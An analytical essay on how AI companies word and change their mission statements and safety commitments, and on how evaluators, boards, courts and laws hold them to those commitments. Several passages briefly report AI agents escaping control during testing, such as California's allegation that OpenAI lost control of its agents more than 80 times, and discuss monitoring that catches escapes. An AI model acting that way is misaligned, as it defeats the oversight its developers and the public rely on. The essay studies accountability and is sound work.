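| 2018 | OpenAI removes the passage about belonging to a larger community and sharing its plans. |
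| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity". |
| 2021 | OpenAI will now build general-purpose AI and deploy it itself. "Most likely to benefit" becomes "benefits". |
| 2022 | OpenAI adds "safely" before "benefits humanity". |
| 2024 | One sentence replaces the whole text: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". |

The last change removed every mention of safety, along with the promises about financial return and sharing the benefits widely and evenly. Some press coverage exaggerated the history. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, seems to have counted the six versions rather than the five changes between them. Gioino also writes that "safely" was in every earlier return, but the texts in the article include it only for 2022 and 2023. All the earlier versions mentioned "safe" AI technology.

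Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the accountability of non-profits at Tufts University, noticed the deletion in a return released in November 2025. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports that he takes it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now prioritises profits over safety. He also argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's two boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it.

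OpenAI had already explained the rewording when it announced its restructuring. In a passage that Gioino quotes, it wrote that it planned to achieve the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI, and that its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal". It still mentions safety when discussing the mission on its website.

Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger than the point about motives. OpenAI's Charter had stated the mission in almost the same words since 2018, so the 2024 tax return partly brought the tax wording into line with what the company had been telling the public. But under the agreement with California, the company's directors may consider only the mission in decisions on safety and security, and a mission that mentioned safety would give them clearer instructions. The loss of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" may also be more revealing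 than the loss of "safely", and the passage Gioino quotes doesn't explain it.

To see how OpenAI's mission had changed, a reader had to download nine tax returns and compare them. Willison did this with software programmers use to track changes in code. OpenAI could have published the same comparison in an afternoon.

### The 2018 Charter and the 2026 principles

Similarly, OpenAI hasn't made clear whether its Charter's promise to help a rival still stands after the principles it published in April 2026. Both texts oppose the concentration of power, and a company can both help a rival and keep the April promise of democratic decisions.

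OpenAI's April 2026 promise to be transparent about changes would be a good reason to settle this. On a strict reading, the promise covers only later changes, but OpenAI could still list every promise in the Charter and mark it as kept, changed or withdrawn. This would be more useful than a new essay about its values, which wouldn't show whether a missing promise was dropped on purpose.

Google's revision of its AI principles in February 2025 was easier to interpret. The 2018 version listed four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The new version has no such list. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and supports AI whose likely benefits substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks.

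This replaced a constraint with a judgement about harms and benefits. The 2018 text ruled out a system for aiming missiles, however useful it might be to a democratic government, while the 2025 text would let Google build one if it thought the benefits were large enough.

Google left the original announcement online and added a note directing readers to the new principles. Its executives wrote about global competition for leadership in AI and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on national security. Some people will find that a good reason to work on weapons, but it doesn't obviously explain why a company should drop its rule about surveillance. Google should have quoted the deleted list and explained why it removed each item, rather than giving a general account of how the world had changed.

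### Rules for reporting results

A developer should define success before it knows the result, and then report the result in the same terms. Companies that choose which results to report after seeing them will nearly always have something good to report. In the foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic reports that cyberdefenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. Without an earlier target or a count of how many flaws people have fixed, readers can't tell whether this is more or less than Anthropic hoped for.

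The company should grade each part of a goal as met, partly met or missed, and list what is missing from any part graded below "met". It should give both the date it finished the work and the date it announced the result. Anthropic reported one goal as complete a day after its deadline and another seven days after, and its log doesn't show whether the work itself was late.

Strict grading could lead companies to set easy goals. It helps if they publish how confident they are of meeting each goal, as Anthropic already does. Anthropic uses words such as "moderate" and "high", but percentages would let readers check whether its confidence was justified. Suppose a company sets ten unrelated goals and gives itself a 70% chance of meeting each. It should expect to miss about three. The chance of meeting all ten would be 0.7^10, or about 3%, so a perfect record would suggest that the goals were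 easier than the company had claimed or that it had graded itself generously.

### Rules for changing the text

Old versions should stay public, with the changes marked. Anthropic does this well for its safety policy. The company has kept every version since 2023 and provides a redline, a copy that marks each change, for four of the seven revisions up to May 2026. Version 3.0, which removed the promise to pause, has no redline, but one would not have helped much because Anthropic rewrote almost everything. For a complete rewrite, a table showing what happened to each old promise is better.

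A company that changes the text should give its reasons and separate new evidence from failure to deliver. Many changes are changes of priority, as when Anthropic postponed Phase 1 to work on other security improvements. A change of priority is a legitimate reason, but a company can describe almost any failure as one. It would help if the company also stated in writing whether it would have made the same change had the work been on schedule.

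A change to the text should never apply to a period that is already past. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of model tests three days after the three-month limit in its policy. It then extended the limit to six months, explaining that the extra days had improved the tests and that it wanted to avoid rushed ones. Under the new limit, those tests would have been early. Anthropic was right to report the miss before changing the rule, even if three extra months seem a lot for a three-day delay.

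Developers should also give advance notice before changing promises that people rely on. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that people had relied on the commitments, and that breaking them does harm even when the reasons are good. He still gives Anthropic credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep them. Both views support being careful about which aims a company calls commitments. For the aims it does call commitments, a notice period of, say, 60 days would give employees, customers and regulators time to object or change their plans.

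The table applies these rules to an invented company that had promised to tell outside organisations within ten days if its agents did something to their systems.

| Field | Entry in the change log |
|---|---|
| Old wording | "We will notify the organisation within 10 days of the agent's action." |
| New wording | "We will notify the organisation within 15 days of the agent's action." |
| Result under the old wording | Missed. We gave notice on time in 9 of 14 cases from July to September 2027. |
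| New evidence | Some agents now run for four days, and we can't search their records until they finish. |
| Failure to deliver | We hired the search team two months late, which caused three of the five delays. |
| Would we have made this change if we had been on schedule? | Yes, but we would have asked for 14 days. |
| Date of this entry | 15 October 2027 |
| Takes effect | For actions on or after 14 December 2027. The old limit applies to all earlier actions, including any we haven't found yet. |

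The last line prevents the company from improving its record by waiting a few weeks to look for old incidents, which it could do if the new limit applied to every incident it found after 14 December.

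## Who checks the statement and when the law enforces it

The invented company's change log shows on-time notice in 9 of 14 cases, but the company wrote the log and holds the records behind it. If it left out a fifteenth case, readers would not know. Someone outside the company has to examine the records and be free to publish what they find.

| Checker | What they may see | What they may publish | Who can dismiss them |
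|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Whatever their jobs require, which can be a great deal | Very little, except where the law protects them | Their managers |
| Board or trust | Almost anything they ask for, though managers prepare most of what they read | Usually only what the company agrees to | Shareholders, or whoever appointed them |
| Paid reviewer | What the contract allows | What the contract allows | The company, by hiring someone else |
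| Independent evaluator | What the company agrees to share | Its own findings, often after redactions | The company, by ending its access |
| Regulator | What it can demand by law | Its findings and legal complaints, usually without trade secrets | Voters or elected officials |
| Court | What the two sides produce, or what it orders them to produce | Its judgment and much of the evidence | Nobody the company controls |

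The people who know most about a developer's work are usually the least free to publish what they know. An engineer may learn that a safety test went badly months before any regulator does, but could risk their career by talking about it. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It doesn't protect someone who only thinks the company rated its performance on an ordinary goal too generously.

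Boards and trusts can look further, but only if they choose to. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it didn't, and thinks it should at least do so next time.

An evaluator can refuse payment and still depend on the company it evaluates. METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although AI companies let it use their models for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Updates* page records about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR could therefore keep operating after a dispute with Anthropic, but it would lose its inside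 access to the company.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

- At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, which they can criticize in public.
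- At the third, they have access similar to an employee's, on much the same publishing terms.

Six METR employees have third-level access, with company computers and office space, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has first-level access to review the Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. A company with a right of approval could publish seven favourable reviews, block three bad ones and appear to have a perfect record. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but a good review deserves less weight if the company could have suppressed a bad one.

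### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and internal staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

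METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index of test scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI.

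It also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An evaluator with less access might have published one of the earlier views.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without these rights, readers could mistake a redacted report for a complete one.

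Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a good one, since an explanation of what speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to speed it up.

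However, it is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, not from every other qualified reader. A second reader would be useful here because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report. A developer could also arrange a second reading itself:

"Our evaluator may publish its conclusions without our approval. We may remove technical details that would help a competitor. A second evaluator, bound to keep those details secret, will read the full report and publish whether it agrees. If we end either evaluator's access, we will publish our reasons within seven days."

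### What triggers a review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic describes the dangers of its models and argues that it is managing them. Its safety policy requires outside review once the company has AI that greatly accelerates AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review.

METR reviewed two of the reports before Anthropic said it had met the threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave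 that evidence out.

The August report was a more direct test of the threshold, because Anthropic's policy refers to AI progress at double the normal rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above twofold seemed "plausible".

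METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is less than two, but by far less than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That seems right, and nobody outside Anthropic could have raised the point without seeing the private version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research.

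To its credit, Anthropic had invited METR's scrutiny early. But under the policy's wording, a company that was slow to declare that a model had reached the threshold could also delay the review that might reveal this. The company could remove this problem by promising an outside review of at least one Risk Report a year, whatever it believes about its models.

### When charity law can enforce a mission

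An evaluator can embarrass a company but can't order it to do anything. A court can order it to act if the law treats the company's aim as binding and someone entitled to sue does so in time.

Charity law gives a mission its strongest legal force. In California, a charity holds its assets in trust for the purposes in its founding documents, and the attorney general can sue if it uses them for something else. A more specific purpose rules out more uses. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a charity founded to run a hospital in Los Angeles wanted to lease out the building and spend much of the rent on clinics for the poor. In 1977 an appeal court held that it had to keep using its assets to run a hospital. The clinics would surely have qualified if the charity's only purpose had been to benefit humanity.

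A vague mission can still matter when an official has some other power over the charity. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to ChatGPT. According to Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025), they said that safe deployment "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. OpenAI's most recent tax return at the time still had the word "safely" in its mission, but the next return, released that November, left it out.

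No court ruled on the two officials' reading of the mission. But OpenAI needed them not to block its restructuring, as The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) explains. Within two months, OpenAI had agreed to much more specific duties. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the newspaper that his office would let OpenAI work out how to make ChatGPT safe and was "interested in the outcome".

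Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. *Musk v. OpenAI* could have produced a ruling on whether it had done so, but Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the verdict left that question undecided.

Vague wording makes it harder to judge whether a lawsuit comes too late. Suppose a donor has three years to sue from when they should have noticed a breach. If OpenAI broke its mission by creating a for-profit arm in 2019, the donor's deadline passed in 2022. If it did so by restructuring in October 2025, the deadline is October 2028. A promise to benefit humanity doesn't make clear which of these events was a breach, if either was. The date of a breach would be obvious if the promise were more specific, such as "we will never pay investors a profit".

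California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, so that official may still be able to bring a case when a donor can't.

### Delaware's public benefit statement

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations is weaker, but it does require the company to send its shareholders a statement at least once every two years. The statement must cover both the public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. For each, it must include the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress, objective facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success.

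This comes close to requiring an operational goal. But the board chooses the objectives and standards, so the result can still be empty. The table gives two possible statements for a company that sells an AI tutor.

| Required part | An empty statement | A useful statement |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Advance education through AI | Raise the mathematics scores of pupils who use our tutor |
| Standard | Feedback from schools | Gain over similar pupils without the tutor after one year, with a target of 5 points |
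| Facts | 400 schools sent positive comments | A gain of 2 points among 3,000 pupils |
| Assessment | A successful two years | Missed |

A board could argue that both satisfy the statute. The company also doesn't have to publish its statement unless its charter or bylaws require it, so Anthropic's public annual report goes further than the law requires.

Few people can enforce the underlying duty to balance profit with public benefit. Shareholders can sue over it only if they together own at least 2% of the company, a stake worth $25 billion at OpenAI's November valuation. Once a company lists its shares, $2 million worth is enough. Members of the public can't sue as intended beneficiaries. A court will generally accept a decision by informed directors with no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Very few decisions would fail that test when the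 company's purpose is as broad as the long-term benefit of humanity.

### Puffery and the incentive to stay vague

A company can also face legal action for a false statement, whether or not its charter mentions the subject. Under US consumer law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Securities law lets investors sue over false statements of important facts.

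Both kinds of law make an exception for "puffery", meaning statements so vague or promotional that no reasonable person would rely on them. "We are deeply committed to safety" is a typical example. A court can dismiss a claim over such a statement without considering whether it was true.

Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that it was committed to safety and published its mines' injury rate. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors alleged that the rate was false. A federal court let their case go ahead, and they later received a $265 million settlement. Their case would have been much weaker if Massey had only said it was committed to safety.

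Goldman Sachs fared better with general statements, including that its clients' interests always came first. Investors sued after regulators accused the bank of misleading clients. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that how generic a statement is can be relevant to whether it affected the share price, and in 2023 an appeals court refused to let the investors sue as a group. Vagueness helped the bank much as it does in a puffery defense, although the decision concerned share prices.

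These rules give companies a reason to avoid precise promises. Two developers might each review 98% of safety alerts within an hour. If one tells the public, "We take monitoring seriously," and the other writes, "Our staff review every alert within an hour," only the second has said something false, even though they are equally careful. Its lawyers would probably advise it to be as vague as the first.

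Better drafting removes some of this risk. The legal danger in the second developer's original statement came from the word "every", so the developer could instead write, "Our target is to review 95% of alerts within an hour, and we will publish the actual figure every quarter." This is just as easy to check, and it is true. But the company would still have to publish a figure that might be bad, which a competitor can avoid by publishing nothing.

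### Disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU

Disclosure laws make every large developer publish something, which reduces the advantage of staying silent. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are statutes. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter |
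|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Broadly the same large developers | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework, much as in California | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk; full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
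| Duty to follow it | Yes | Yes | Signatories undertake to implement their frameworks; the AI Act requires all such developers to assess and reduce systemic risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Published in July 2025; the European Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026 |

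SB 53 discourages vagueness by requiring a large developer's framework to cover certain topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

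However, the developer still chooses its own thresholds, and because it must follow what it wrote, it can reduce its legal risk by writing vaguer rules. Fortune reported an early example in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant only models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Clearer wording would have protected the public if it required the safeguards for this model, or protected OpenAI from the accusation if it didn't.

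Regulators could fix this by specifying how exact a threshold must be. For example, they could require developers to state a test, a score and the action that follows for each threshold.

A company with €30 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €900 million under the AI Act, but only up to $1 million for a single violation in California. Bad publicity would probably hurt such a company more than California's fine.

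SB 53 also covers only part of a typical statement of aims. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Under this law, a developer that promises to share AI's gains with everyone doesn't have to publish a plan for doing so.

### Investigations, lawsuits and the White House Accord

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. The commission can act against deceptive or unfair practices. Only a deception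 case would have to rely on the companies' published claims.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, also combines both approaches. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or comfort. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight.

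This part of the case depends on specific assurances OpenAI published, not on its mission. Witnesses and records can show whether anyone was watching a test. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It would be much harder to prove from the same facts that AGI will not benefit all of humanity.

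The nuisance claim doesn't require a false statement, so a developer can't protect itself completely by staying vague. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It says it has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court has yet tested the allegations.

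The suit also shows that a regulator can struggle to get documents it has a right to see. Bonta's office served a subpoena in September and complains that OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. METR may have learned more about Anthropic, which invited it in, than California learned about OpenAI through its subpoena. If the case continues, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over more.

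OpenAI was already facing suits from at least eight states over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General has filed a complaint under the state's law against deceptive and unfair practices, seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable. If that attempt succeeded, executives would have a strong reason to check safety claims before publishing them, or to publish fewer.

The federal government has mostly asked companies to police themselves. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of checking that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

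- controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, and prevent unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and none of the four layers requires the auditor to publish anything, so a company could comply fully while the public learned nothing.

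The accord doesn't mention the companies' missions, but it depends on their aims because the auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. If a company intends its monitoring to catch half of all escapes, monitoring that catches half meets that standard. Each company could instead tell its auditor to use its published safety framework as the standard, and let the auditor publish the result. The signatories also state in the accord that they are "committed to doing this", so the FTC might question a signatory that never hired an auditor about that statement.

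## Whether specific aims change what organisations do

A court or an auditor can check whether a company followed its written aims, but it is much harder to tell whether writing them down made any difference, because the company might have done the same thing anyway. For example, a developer that promises to test every model for biological risks may only be describing what its staff already do.

To measure how an aim's wording affects behaviour, researchers need a comparison, such as a similar group with a vaguer aim. Psychologists have made hundreds of these comparisons for individuals, but nobody seems to have made one for AI developers. A drafter therefore has to rely on evidence about other people and organisations, and on studies that score AI companies without a comparison.

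### Goals for people and teams

In a typical goal-setting experiment, researchers give one group a specific, difficult goal, such as solving 20 problems in ten minutes, and tell another group to do its best. In 2002, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed much of this research, summarised 35 years of it. In the meta-analyses they cited, which pool the results of many studies, people with specific, difficult goals outperformed those told to do their best by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. This means that the average person with such a goal did better than about 66% to 79% of the other group.

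Specific goals can work outside the laboratory too. In 1975 Latham and James Baldes reported on the drivers of 36 logging trucks, who had been loading them to about 60% of the legal maximum weight. After managers set a goal of 94%, loads rose to about 90% within a few months. The study had no control group, but it is hard to think of anything else that would have raised the loads so much so quickly.

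Locke and Latham found that goals work best when people accept them and get feedback on their progress, and that the effect is smaller on complex tasks. The results therefore apply fairly well to a security team that has to report incidents within ten days, since the team can see its delays and act on them. They apply poorly to an aim like solving alignment, because researchers may not know for years whether they have made progress. AI companies can also usually reword their goals and decide for themselves whether they have met them, which the truck drivers couldn't do.

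Specific goals can also do harm. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) accept that specific, challenging goals motivate people far better than a request to do their best. But they list side effects, including neglecting whatever the goal leaves out, taking bad risks, cheating and learning less.

In an experiment by Barry Staw and Richard Boettger, students corrected a paragraph that had mistakes in both grammar and content. Those given a specific goal were less likely to fix both kinds than those asked to do their best. In another experiment, by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and Bambi Douma, people made words from sets of letters and marked their own work. Those with a specific target were more likely to claim words they hadn't made, especially if they had fallen just short. An AI company that judges whether it has met its own goals is in a similar position, although to overstate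 its results it would usually have to mislead more people.

In the early 1990s the American retailer Sears set its car-repair staff a sales goal of $147 an hour, and they responded by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs.

Locke and Latham replied in the same year, accusing their critics of relying on anecdotes and misreporting research. In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), the critics repeated that goal setting is like a strong medicine, which can help but also does systematic harm, so managers should prescribe it carefully and monitor it closely. Much of the disagreement is about how often goals backfire in ordinary workplaces, which neither side had counted. A developer can act on both views by setting specific targets and checking for damage to things the targets leave out.

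### Mission statements and financial performance

Mission statements are much vaguer than the goals in these experiments, and their effects are harder to find. In *Looking for the value of mission statements*, Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer (2011) reviewed 20 years of studies that compared mission statements with companies' financial performance. Some studies found significant benefits, while others found no relationship or a small negative one. The pooled results showed a small positive relationship, which varied with how researchers measured the statements and the performance.

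Studies of mission statements have produced mixed results. *Does Mission Matter?* (Bart and Baetz, 1994) examined 136 large Canadian organisations and concluded that mission statements alone may be of little value. *Mission statements* (Sidhu, 2003) examined multimedia firms in the Netherlands and found support for the idea that a mission statement can improve performance. A later review, *The real mission of the mission statement*, concluded that companies use mission statements widely but research on them lacks good theory.

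Even the small positive relationship may not be causal, since successful companies may have more time and money for writing mission statements. It also concerns only financial performance, so it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's mission helps the company benefit everyone.

The closest evidence on whether a checkable mission does more good than a vague one comes from US federal agencies, where vague goals are correlated with poor ratings. This correlation does not establish that vague goals cause poor ratings.

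### A code of ethics for software developers

A constraint might affect conduct even if a mission doesn't, because it specifies what staff must not do. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this with 63 students and 105 professional developers, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body.

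The researchers asked participants to imagine starting work as a lead developer. They randomly chose about half to see the code, and told the others only that strong ethical standards were central to the company's culture. Both groups then faced the same 11 dilemmas, many of them based on real cases. The comparison resembles a drafter's choice between detailed rules and a general statement about being responsible.

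The code had no statistically significant effect on any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. In one dilemma, 84% of professionals chose to stay late rather than download sensitive data to a personal drive, whether or not they had seen the code. In another, which resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, 43% of the professionals who had seen the code said they would write software to evade a test, compared with 38% of those who hadn't.

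The study could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would usually have detected a difference on a single dilemma only if that difference was roughly 27 percentage points or more, and correcting for testing 11 dilemmas makes detection harder. McNamara and colleagues also cite six earlier studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

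The dilemmas were hypothetical, so participants faced no consequences for ignoring the code, whereas an engineer who ignored a developer's stop condition could lose their job. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of posting rules on a website than about the effect of enforcing them.

In an incidental finding, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 said they would. The researchers didn't assign knowledge of the scandal at random, so those 19 may have differed in other ways. Still, putting a real case beside each constraint may help, and it would take a developer very little effort.

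### What AI companies write and what they do

Studies that grade AI companies measure different things under similar names. Some grade the text of a company's promises, some grade what the company has published about keeping them, and a few grade results.

Stelling and colleagues grade only the text of safety frameworks, and take it at face value. OpenAI scored 33%, just behind Anthropic, and Cohere came last with 8%. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, and the paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A company can score well on this measure without keeping its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, despite committing in its framework to share such results. An earlier draft of that framework included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's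 cybersecurity thresholds, and the final version, published the following month, left the thresholds out.

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept their commitments to the White House, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. A company with excellent but secret practices would score badly, which matters most for the security of model weights. The average score for model weight security is 23% in the paper's results and 17% in its abstract. The difference seems to come entirely from Palantir, which gets full marks in the results table and zero in the text.

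For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Its experts graded companies in up to six areas each, judging for themselves which indicators mattered most. Anthropic had the highest average, 2.66, and Mistral the lowest, 0.33, on a scale where an A is 4.0.

Two of the institute's six areas separate written policies from results fairly well. "Safety Frameworks" grades the published policies, while "Current Harms" covers models' scores on safety tests, the strength of some safeguards, serious incidents and military use. The table compares these grades with Stelling and colleagues' percentage scores for framework text and Wang and colleagues' percentage scores for published conduct.

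| Company | Framework text (score) | Framework text (grade) | Published conduct (score) | Current harms (grade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | 80% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 83% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 77% | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | 67% | D− |
| xAI | 16% | D | – | F |
| Z.ai | – | D− | – | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D− | – | C− |
| DeepSeek | – | F | – | D− |
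| Mistral | – | F | – | F |

The companies with the best texts also have the best grades for current harms. When the grades are converted to numbers, the correlation between the two sets is about 0.7, but without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind it falls to about 0.1 among the other six companies. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, yet they did better on current harms than Meta and xAI, which have. With so few companies, these figures are very uncertain, and experts who liked a company's policies may also have graded its results generously.

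Even a correlation here wouldn't show that the policies caused the results, because companies that care about safety probably write more about it and also do more about it. The White House study has a similar problem. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies report whether they changed anything after making a commitment, which would be a simple and useful addition to any statement of aims.

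### The companies' objections

Mistral objects that the index penalises companies like itself that release their model weights. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The objection is fair for some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework. A company that can't recall its models after release has more reason to explain beforehand how it decides what to release.

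Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. This probably affects the "Existential Safety" grades, none of which was above a D+, more than the results of standard safety tests. Readers who distrust the panel can use the separate grades and ignore the overall one.

Other companies have been less specific. The American Bazaar reports that, in response to an edition of the index, Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety as its models became more capable, and OpenAI said it shares its frameworks and tests and keeps strengthening its protections. xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply that read "Legacy media lies."

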